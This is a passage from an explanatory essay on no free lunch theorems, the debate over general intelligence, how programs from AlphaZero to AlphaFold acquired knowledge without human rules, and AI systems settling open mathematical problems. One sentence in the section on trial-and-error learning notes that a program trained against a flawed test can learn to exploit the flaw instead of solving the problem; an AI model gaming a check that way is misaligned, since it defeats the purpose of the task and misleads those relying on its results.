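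Another version of the theorem, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, concerns individual tasks rather than an average over problems. For every learner, there is a task on which it will probably do badly but another learner would succeed perfectly. This matters only if such tasks ever come up.

### Which sets of problems the theorems cover

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley determined exactly which sets of functions the search theorem applies to. If every function in a set is equally likely, all methods perform alike if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. For example, the set 001, 010 and 100 is closed. The set of four non-decreasing functions, 000, 001, 011 and 111, is not closed, because moving the 1 in 001 to the middle gives 010, which is outside the set.

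Closed sets are rare. The drilling functions fall into four groups according to how many 1s they have, and a closed set must contain all or none of each group, so only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint proved a general formula for this fraction in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With eight points instead of three, the fraction is about 4 in 10^75.

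This count does not show that the theorem fails to apply to real problems, since they are not drawn at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint saw this gap and offered a better argument based on how values vary between neighbouring points. On a map of a mountain, two points a metre apart never differ by the mountain's full height. Shuffling the heights could put the summit next to the valley floor, so the set of maps that obey this rule is not closed under shuffling. They proved that any such limit on steepness violates the theorem's condition, as does a limit on the number of separate low points.

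The theorem also extends to cases where some functions are more likely than others. All search methods then perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely. If the functions were maps of terrain, for example, a map of a real mountain would have to be as likely as a map with the same heights scattered at random.

Breaking the no free lunch condition guarantees only that some method has an advantage, which may be tiny. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that if simple functions are more likely than complicated ones, some methods must beat others in large enough search spaces, but adds that the advantage need not be big.

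Wolpert and Macready had already acknowledged that no real class of problems is uniformly distributed. They replied that structure alone doesn't justify choosing one method over another, because the method has to match the particular structure. If a driller knows that water follows some pattern but has no idea which, starting to drill from the right is no better than starting from the left. The practical question is therefore whether natural problems share enough structure for one method to exploit it widely.

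### Structure from physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick ask in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) how neural networks can succeed when there are so many more possible functions than networks of practical size. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) quotes their estimate that a typical function from n yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output takes at least 2^n bits to describe, because there are 2^(2^n) such functions. With more than 260 inputs, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

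They answer that physics produces only a minute fraction of these functions. The equations that describe physical systems tend to combine only a few variables at a time, things mostly affect their immediate surroundings, and the same laws apply in different places. For example, a row of 1,000 small magnets, each pointing up or down, has 2^1000 possible arrangements, and a rule that assigns an arbitrary energy to each arrangement requires that many numbers. If the energy comes only from interactions between pairs, 499,500 numbers are enough. If only neighbours interact, 999 are enough, and if every neighbouring pair interacts equally strongly, one is enough.

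This explains how a small network can represent useful functions, but not how training finds them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* makes this objection and argues that the more interesting question is how networks discover the statistical regularities that let them recognise a dog from individual pixels. Blum and Rivest's theorem about a tiny neural network illustrates that a solution can exist without being easy to find.

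### Simplicity in data and in learners

Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Most strings have no such program because there are far more strings than short programs. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits, and at most one in 2^99 by a hundred.

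They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the program needed to unpack each. Uniformly random data would almost certainly not compress this far. When they shuffled the data first, the reviews took up 837 megabytes and the speech 9.69 gigabytes. Much of the saving for the reviews therefore came from patterns in the order of the data, not just from wasteful encoding. The effect was much smaller for speech.

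A shared preference for simplicity would help a learner only if it extended across different kinds of problems. Researchers tested this by turning each row of data tables, on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays, into an image with one pixel for each column. A small image-recognition network trained on these images performed well, even though neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation to each other. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy on new data. The experiment is good evidence that a learner built for one kind of data can suit others, but it does not show that such a learner is the best choice for tables.

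Goldblum and colleagues also examined language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly.

Untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences more often than chance. The measure was the length of the shortest block that generates a 100-bit sequence when repeated. It averaged 98.36 bits for random sequences and about 98.00 for untrained networks. After training on text, the averages ranged from 46 to 61 bits, depending on network size. The untrained networks' preference for simplicity is statistically clear but very slight, so the trained models got most of theirs from data.

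Practitioners often take the no free lunch theorems to mean that somebody must choose a suitable learning algorithm for each problem. As a counterexample, Goldblum and colleagues combined GoogLeNet, a small image-recognition network, with ViT, a large one. The combined system used the small network unless the data favoured the large one.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
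|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much smaller image datasets than ImageNet. The combined network matched the better of its two parts on two of the three datasets and fell about three points short on the third. All three tasks involve classifying images, so the comparison tests adaptation to different amounts of data more than to different subjects.

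For a wider choice of learners, the researchers considered a program that picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples. They calculated that, with more than 99 percent probability, the chosen model's measured accuracy would be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on new examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so a program can feasibly choose among a huge number of candidates. But the calculation doesn't guarantee that any of the candidates is good.

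Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically how real-world data are distributed, and that their findings may not hold for all datasets. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) raises the related question of what simplicity is relative to. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, but the amount can be large compared with a small dataset.

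The 2026 paper also argues that using past success to justify a preference for simplicity brings back the problem of induction, which is how to justify expecting past patterns to continue. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in the 18th century, and the experiments do not solve it. But people also rely on past patterns to predict the future, so the problem gives no reason to expect machines to be worse at prediction than people.

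### The dispute over general intelligence

François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning software Keras, used the search theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence is always specialised, and that humans are good at being human in the same way that octopuses are good at being octopuses.

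The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a detailed response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It quotes Aaronson's comment that citing the theorem to establish anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". It then uses the example of predicting coin flips to explain how one learner can be more general than another in a world with patterns.

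Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of heads after M heads and N tails as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). The estimate starts at one half and adapts to the coin's bias. A fixed estimate of 73 percent is slightly better for a coin with exactly that bias, but much worse for most other biased coins.

The disadvantage of this flexibility is small. Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row. Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1 in 1,001, while a rule that always assigns heads a 50 percent chance gives it about 1 in 10^301. For any particular sequence with exactly 500 heads, Laplace's rule gives a probability only about 25 times lower than the 50 percent rule does. Each rule's probabilities must sum to 1 across all possible sequences, so the enormous gains Laplace's rule makes on a few patterned sequences are offset by modest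 losses on each of a vast number of patternless ones.

MIRI ranks people above Laplace's rule because people also notice patterns such as a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails. It places Solomonoff induction at the top, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The ranking shows that generality comes in degrees, but not how far a practical machine could surpass people, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. MIRI accepts that people would fail in a universe where the future bore no relation to the past, but still considers them more general than octopuses because people can walk on the Moon.

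The argument resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence did not exist and that human intelligence only seemed general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to explore large trees of moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

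Hassabis's distinction answers the claim that a general learner must succeed on every possible problem. His appeal to unlimited resources is weaker, because an ordinary computer with enough memory can also run any program, and this doesn't make it intelligent. LeCun's chess example is no evidence that AI is limited to human ability. If people are specialised and machines already beat them at chess, machines could surpass them at other tasks too.

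Two papers from 2026 renew the theoretical argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses the search theorem to reject definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks are likely to occur. Both are right about a learner for all possible problems, but neither rules out a learner that is general across the problems of our world, which are the ones that concern people who build AI or worry about it.

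The theorems show that every learner needs assumptions, known as its inductive bias, to learn anything beyond the examples it has seen. (The dispute over the Ingenia theorem is partly about what such assumptions can achieve.) They do not rule out a machine that is broadly better than people, because they apply to people as well. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than an octopus or a coin toss, yet people outperform both on many real problems. On the four non-decreasing functions, the driller who starts from the right beats the other driller on two and ties on two. In the same way, one learner could match or beat another on every problem that actually occurs.

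Any machine will still do badly at something. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even very capable systems may fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and that such errors alone don't rule out outstanding general intelligence. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that trade-offs in evolved minds need not apply to artificial ones, in reply to the possible objection that being better at some real tasks makes a mind worse at others. For example, a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can add memory for one task without taking it from another.

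## Whether problem-solving knowledge must come from people

Lighthill's second claim was that heuristics work only because people supply the knowledge in them. For about 25 years after his survey, most successful programs fitted that description. Since then, programs have learned much of the knowledge he thought people would have to supply, either from data or by trial and error.

### Hand-entered knowledge after 1973

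The best-known AI products of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected by questioning specialists. MYCIN, written at Stanford, used several hundred such rules to diagnose blood infections. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check orders for computers, eventually had thousands. Collecting these rules took so much work that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

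Chess programs relied on people in the same way. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using alpha-beta search and an evaluation function that people had designed. According to *PAWN* (2026), other programs followed this approach for another decade. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the leading program Stockfish measured in a position at the time, including the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. These programs far surpassed human players, but *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) argues that their designers' own mastery of chess came to limit them.

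Lighthill had reported that nobody considered learning programs applicable to chess, but they were applied to it well before programs could do without human knowledge. Meep, one of the earlier programs that Silver and colleagues describe, started with random weights, learned by playing against itself and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. But people had chosen which features of a position it measured, and it learned only how much weight to give each one. In backgammon, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned to play respectably in the early 1990s when given only the positions of the pieces, but the versions that approached world-champion strength also used features designed by people.

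### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned both what to look for and how much it mattered. Given a position, its neural network produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search then explores lines of play one at a time, favouring moves that have a high probability from the network, have led to good positions so far, or have rarely been tried. The share of the search's visits that each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities, because the search has examined some of the consequences.

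AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way, and training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the predicted result. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability and π(a) is the search's share of visits. The last term penalizes large values of the network's parameters, θ. Suppose the network assigns a move 5 percent probability, but the search spends 40 percent of its visits on it. Training raises the network's probability towards 40 percent, so the next search starts from a better guess and can improve on it again.

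AlphaZero's network began with random parameters. It trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, which took nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Generating the games took 5,000 TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at 10^47, so AlphaZero trained on roughly 2.9 billion positions, or about one in 10^37, and had to generalise to the rest.

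In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won that match, but under a fixed limit of one minute a move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a fuller test in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each player had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and out of 1,000 games it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

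These figures show how selective the search was, but they don't measure how much computing it needed, because evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more computation than applying Stockfish's formula. The two programs also ran on different kinds of hardware. Silver, Hubert and colleagues write in *AlphaZero* (2018) that a human grandmaster searches only hundreds of moves per decision, while AlphaZero searches tens of thousands.

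The designers gave AlphaZero the rules, a grid representation of the board, and the typical game length and number of legal moves. They gave it no openings, piece values or human games. They also designed the learning method, but Lighthill's claim was about human experience in solving the particular type of problem, and the method worked with nearly the same settings for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Go is the clearest counterexample to his claim. *Learning to Play* notes that no scientist had been able to find successful heuristics for Go, so people could not have supplied the knowledge that AlphaZero used.

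Human chess knowledge has persisted among the strongest programs. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the network in version 16 learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics. Its main rival, the open-source Leela Chess Zero, is built on AlphaZero's method. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design helped Leela beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

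### Playing with little or no search

If learned knowledge can make a search 1,000 times more selective, it might replace the search. Ruoss and colleagues tested this by training a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves. The network scored each legal move and played the one with the best predicted value, without examining any replies. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about 91 percent.

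| Network | What it learned from | Rating without search | Rating with 400 simulated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its own games | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Its own games | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest | Stockfish's evaluations | 2299 | Not tested |
| Monroe and Chalmers's largest | Games an earlier network played against itself | 2385 | Not tested |

The last row comes from a separate test in Monroe and Chalmers's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which tied its rating scale to the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' network. That network also reached 2895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski think this label goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings run high and nobody has tested such networks in classical games. The only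 games they found outside online play were from a five-game exhibition against one strong player. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network won all five.

Search still adds a great deal to playing strength. It raised AlphaZero and Leela by 440 to 480 rating points, enough to score about 93 percent against the same network without search. The self-taught program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rose from a rating of 1,658 with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, although going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 points.

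The networks that play without search also depend on earlier searches. Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days to produce Ruoss and colleagues' training data, and Leela's network learned to imitate its own search. Most of the searching therefore happens during training, and the network can apply the results to positions it has never seen. This works only because chess positions have enough in common that learning about some helps with others.

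### Handwriting, speech and translation

Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to confine speech recognition to tiny vocabularies. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM began to get around this obstacle in the 1970s. If a recording has 100 moments and the speaker makes one of 40 basic sounds at each, there are 40^100 possible sequences, or about 10^160. But if each sound depends only on the one before, a program can keep just the most probable sequence ending in each of the 40 sounds and update these at every moment, which takes about 160,000 steps for the whole recording.

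The program estimates the probabilities from recordings. Because all words are made from the same few dozen sounds, it can add a word without recordings of every speaker saying it. People still had to write pronunciation dictionaries for these systems, but later neural networks learned directly from recordings and transcripts. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio and gets fewer than three words in 100 wrong on clearly read English. On a harder public test that includes meetings and business calls, the leading open models of 2025 got between five and six words in 100 wrong.

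Handwriting recognition became practical even sooner. By the late 1990s, neural networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained on labelled examples were reading millions of American cheques a day. Modern networks misread about 0.2 percent of isolated digits in a standard test and about 3 percent of characters in lines of handwritten English.

Around 1990, IBM researchers began building translation systems that learned from the parliamentary proceedings Canada publishes in both English and French. Neural networks became the dominant method in the 2010s, and by 2024 general-purpose language models were among the best systems in WMT, an annual translation contest. The organisers still titled their findings "MT Is Not Solved Yet", and quality remains uneven for languages with little written material. Lighthill was pessimistic because a translator must know about the subject of the text,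 and he was largely right about that requirement. In "the box was in the pen", only knowledge of sizes shows that the pen is an enclosure. Language models acquire such knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as rules.

| Task in Lighthill's survey | What happened | Main source of the program's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program beat the world champion in 1997 | People at first, later self-play |
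| Handwriting | In commercial use by the 1990s | Labelled examples |
| Speech | Dictation software on sale in the 1990s, now widely used | Transcribed recordings |
| Translation | Useful for everyday text in many languages | Translated and ordinary text |
| Conversation | Language models can discuss almost any subject | Text and people's ratings of answers |
| Coordination of hand and eye | Robots remain clumsier than people in unfamiliar settings | Increasingly demonstrations and simulation |

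Lighthill's general forecast for the 25 years to 2000 was more accurate than his judgements on individual tasks. He was right to doubt the letters from respected scientists suggesting that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and the field divided into specialised communities much as he expected. But speech and handwriting recognition became practical in that period, largely because programs learned from examples.

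### Protein structure prediction

Proteins test the claim outside games and human communication. They also test the complexity argument, because Naam wrote in 2014 (quoted by Gwern) that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult".

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 main kinds, that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could not find its shape by trying every possibility. If a chain has 99 links that can each take three positions, it has about 10^47 possible shapes. Trying ten trillion a second would take more than 10^26 years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

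Theorists proved in the 1990s that finding a protein's best fold is NP-hard in several simplified models. The simplest has only two kinds of amino acid, those that avoid water (H) and those that don't (P). The chain lies on a cubic grid without crossing itself, and the best fold has the most H's next to each other. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that deciding whether a chain can fold to reach a given number of these contacts is NP-complete.

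Their proof is a reduction from bin packing, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether items of various sizes can exactly fill a set of equal bins. They showed how to translate any such puzzle into a chain whose H's can form a perfect cube only if the items fit the bins. William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast approximate method that, for long chains, always achieves at least three-eighths of the maximum number of contacts.

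Evolved proteins are unlikely to resemble the chains in the proof. If a sequence encoded a hard puzzle, the physical chain would probably get stuck in a poor fold too, putting any organism that depended on it at a disadvantage. Natural selection therefore favours sequences that fold reliably. Even useful proteins sometimes misfold, as prions do in mad cow disease, so physical folding does not always reach the best fold either.

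Evolution also leaves clues to a protein's shape. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one may do less harm if the other changes to match. Across related proteins from many species, the two positions therefore tend to vary together, which suggests they are close in space. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to combine such clues with patterns in roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. It did not simulate the folding process or search all possible shapes.

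In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score is the average percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions, after the two structures have been aligned. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scores of about 90 are comparable with laboratory measurements. In the hardest category it scored 87, up from best scores of about 40 in 2016 and about 60 in 2018. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted structures.

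AlphaFold 2 does not contradict Berger and Leighton's theorem, because it cannot find the best fold for every possible chain. Naam was right that exact simulation takes an enormous amount of computation. But his example shows that the outcome of a process can be much easier to predict than the process is to simulate.

Important parts of the wider protein-folding problem remain unsolved in 2026. A predicted structure doesn't show how, or how fast, the protein folds, and many proteins switch between shapes or have regions with no fixed shape. Partly for this reason, AlphaFold 2 produced confident predictions for only 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins in 2021. Predictions are also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, for the effects of single mutations and for how antibodies bind to their targets. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended prediction to combinations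 of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but it still mostly predicts fixed structures.

AlphaFold 2 owed more to human expertise than AlphaZero did. Biologists had known for years that related proteins offer clues to a protein's structure, and DeepMind designed the network to use those clues. But nobody had been able to write down the rules that connect sequences with structures, so no expert could have supplied them to the program.

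### Knowledge from text and from trial and error

A defender of Lighthill could reply that language models have only changed how human knowledge gets into the machine. People wrote the text the models learn from, and they also write example answers and rate the models' replies. This is a good reason not to treat language models as proof that machines can do without human knowledge. But it does not show that programmers must select and enter the knowledge for each task, which was the practical obstacle for expert systems. People also learn most of what they know from others, and they still make discoveries.

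A program needs a source of information other than people to go beyond what people know. For language models, one such source is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained this way without worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a demanding American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

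R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text, so it might only have become better at using what it already knew. Yang Yue and colleagues found evidence for this later in 2025 when they gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with only a few attempts, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds. In those experiments, the reinforcement learning had made good answers more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

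Miłosz and colleagues found a similar limit in chess. A program that learns only from its own attempts cannot reinforce a move it never tries. The researchers trained a Leela network further through self-play without search, which raised its accuracy on puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 percent. The newly solved puzzles were mostly ones where the network had already ranked the right move second or third. It recovered none of the solutions it had originally given a probability below about 5 percent.

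AlphaZero shows that this is not a general limit on trial and error, since it started from random play and surpassed the best existing programs. Its search kept trying moves that the network rated poorly, and the rules of chess gave the correct result of every finished game with almost no computation. Mathematical answers, formal proofs and many computer programs can also be checked reliably. A flawed test is less useful, because a program can learn to exploit the flaw instead of solving the problem.

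These cases refute Lighthill's claim as a general rule. Machines can acquire problem-solving knowledge for themselves where they have enough informative data or a reliable test of success that they can apply many times. Many important tasks have neither. A new drug may need years of trials, and people may disagree about whether a public policy has worked. An AI working on such tasks has to rely more on human judgement, knowledge from related problems or slow experiments, and AlphaZero's success gives little indication of how well it would do.

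## Mathematical proof as a test of the old and new arguments

Mathematics has an unusually reliable test of success, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The 1970s argument was also most exact in mathematics, because Rabin had a theorem about proving statements. In 2024 the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo updated his argument and concluded that AI would not make open mathematical questions much easier to settle. Within two years, AI systems had settled several well-known open questions.

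### Dean and Naibo's argument

Dean and Naibo argue in five steps:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The complexity of deciding which statements are provable accurately measures how difficult that goal is.
3. This complexity is high for a wide range of axioms and rules of inference.
4. If a problem has high complexity, deciding arbitrary instances of it is inherently difficult for any computer that people can build and use.
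5. AI will therefore not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

The claim that mathematical proof has high computational complexity rests on theorems. No algorithm can decide which statements follow from the usual axioms of set theory, or from weaker axioms that still cover ordinary arithmetic. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, but every procedure that decides it is extremely slow on some sentences. In propositional logic, a fast algorithm for recognising formulas that are always true would also solve satisfiability quickly.

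Dean and Naibo do not expect parallel hardware to change this. The chips that run neural networks do many calculations at once, but each has a fixed capacity, so they speed up a search without changing how its running time grows with the size of the problem.

They expect open questions to stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. Even if they are right, a machine could still be a much better mathematician than any person.

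### The Robbins problem and cap sets

By 2024 computers had settled some open questions, such as one about colouring Pythagorean triples. Dean and Naibo answer that the programs used refined brute force, generating candidates and testing them. They add that the questions had a simple logical form, because each was about whether some object passes a mechanical check. A search can confirm that such an object exists by finding one, but no number of checked examples can confirm Goldbach's conjecture, because it concerns every even number above 2.

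One of their cases goes back to the 1930s, when Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

Steve Winker later proved that the three equations are enough if they imply that some x and y satisfy "(x or y) = x". William McCune gave this simpler task to a theorem prover called EQP. After weeks of failed runs with other settings, the program found suitable terms and a 13-line derivation. The successful run took eight days and about 2.6 million attempts to rewrite terms. Dean and Naibo stress that a person had supplied the reduction, and that nothing specific to Boolean algebra guided the order of the search.

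Their cap set example resembles the card game Set, whose cards differ in features such as colour and shape, with three options for each. Three cards match if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards in which no three match. With eight features, there are 6,561 possible cards. The largest known cap set had 496 cards until FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, found one with 512.

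FunSearch used a language model to write short programs that ranked the cards. A fixed procedure went through the cards in that order and kept each one that did not complete a trio. The program's score was the number of cards kept. FunSearch then gave the model two high-scoring programs and prompted it to write a better one. It repeated this loop about 2.5 million times.

"Brute force" is a loose description of this, since FunSearch looked at only a few million of about 10^1975 possible collections. Its developers could not reproduce a related result with a SAT solver or by changing the programs at random. Dean and Naibo admit that nobody has explained why the method worked, and ask whether it was just luck. The complexity argument and its critics disagree about how often a program can skip nearly all of a search, so calling what remains "brute force" does not help either side.

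In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile open question that computers could reasonably be credited with resolving. Their examples of such questions included the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carried a $1 million prize. They did not rule out a computer one day solving such a question, but thought that day "may still be a long way off". They expected AI's influence on mathematics to remain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

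### From olympiads to open questions

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without internet access or mathematical software, and that three former medallists graded them for OpenAI. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of the year below 20 percent. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Its developers told Scientific American that this was progress, because earlier models tended to make up an answer.

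Olympiad problems have known answers, but Dean and Naibo's forecast was about unsolved ones. AI began to solve some of those in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Dean and Naibo had cited borrowing ideas from apparently unrelated fields as one way people settle famous questions without brute force.

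In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and said that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. The conjecture says that every polynomial map of a certain kind has a polynomial inverse. The result fits Dean and Naibo's pattern, because anyone can check an explicit counterexample with algebra. But the conjecture is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the 21st century, one of the lists Dean and Naibo cite as sources of substantial open questions.

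On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Dean and Naibo had mentioned it by name. NPR reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct. It is less clear how much credit the AI deserves. People were already getting close to a solution, and two of them, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

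### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that the research organisation Epoch AI ran under controlled conditions. Unlike announcements of successes, the test shows how often AI fails. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems Erdős posed or popularised, 652 of which were open in August 2026. He picked 68 conjectures that he considered the most difficult and interesting, and required that a solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

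Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no network access. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate checker then confirmed that the model had proved exactly the statement it was given, with no extra assumptions.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. They then gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more.

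| Subject of the conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
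| Growth rates of networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Including the first run, all 172 of Astra's attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) called AI breakthroughs on such problems "real but still fairly uncommon".

The scores probably understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper only had to cite.

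The number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks solutions from any source. Many came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI earlier that month. These outside solutions did not follow the rules of the test, so the total is not a score for any model.

### Formal proofs, independent checks and bare claims

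OpenAI's record is a reason for caution. In October 2025 one of its vice-presidents claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature. A proof in Lean removes the need to trust the model, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof is not evidence that the written one is correct.

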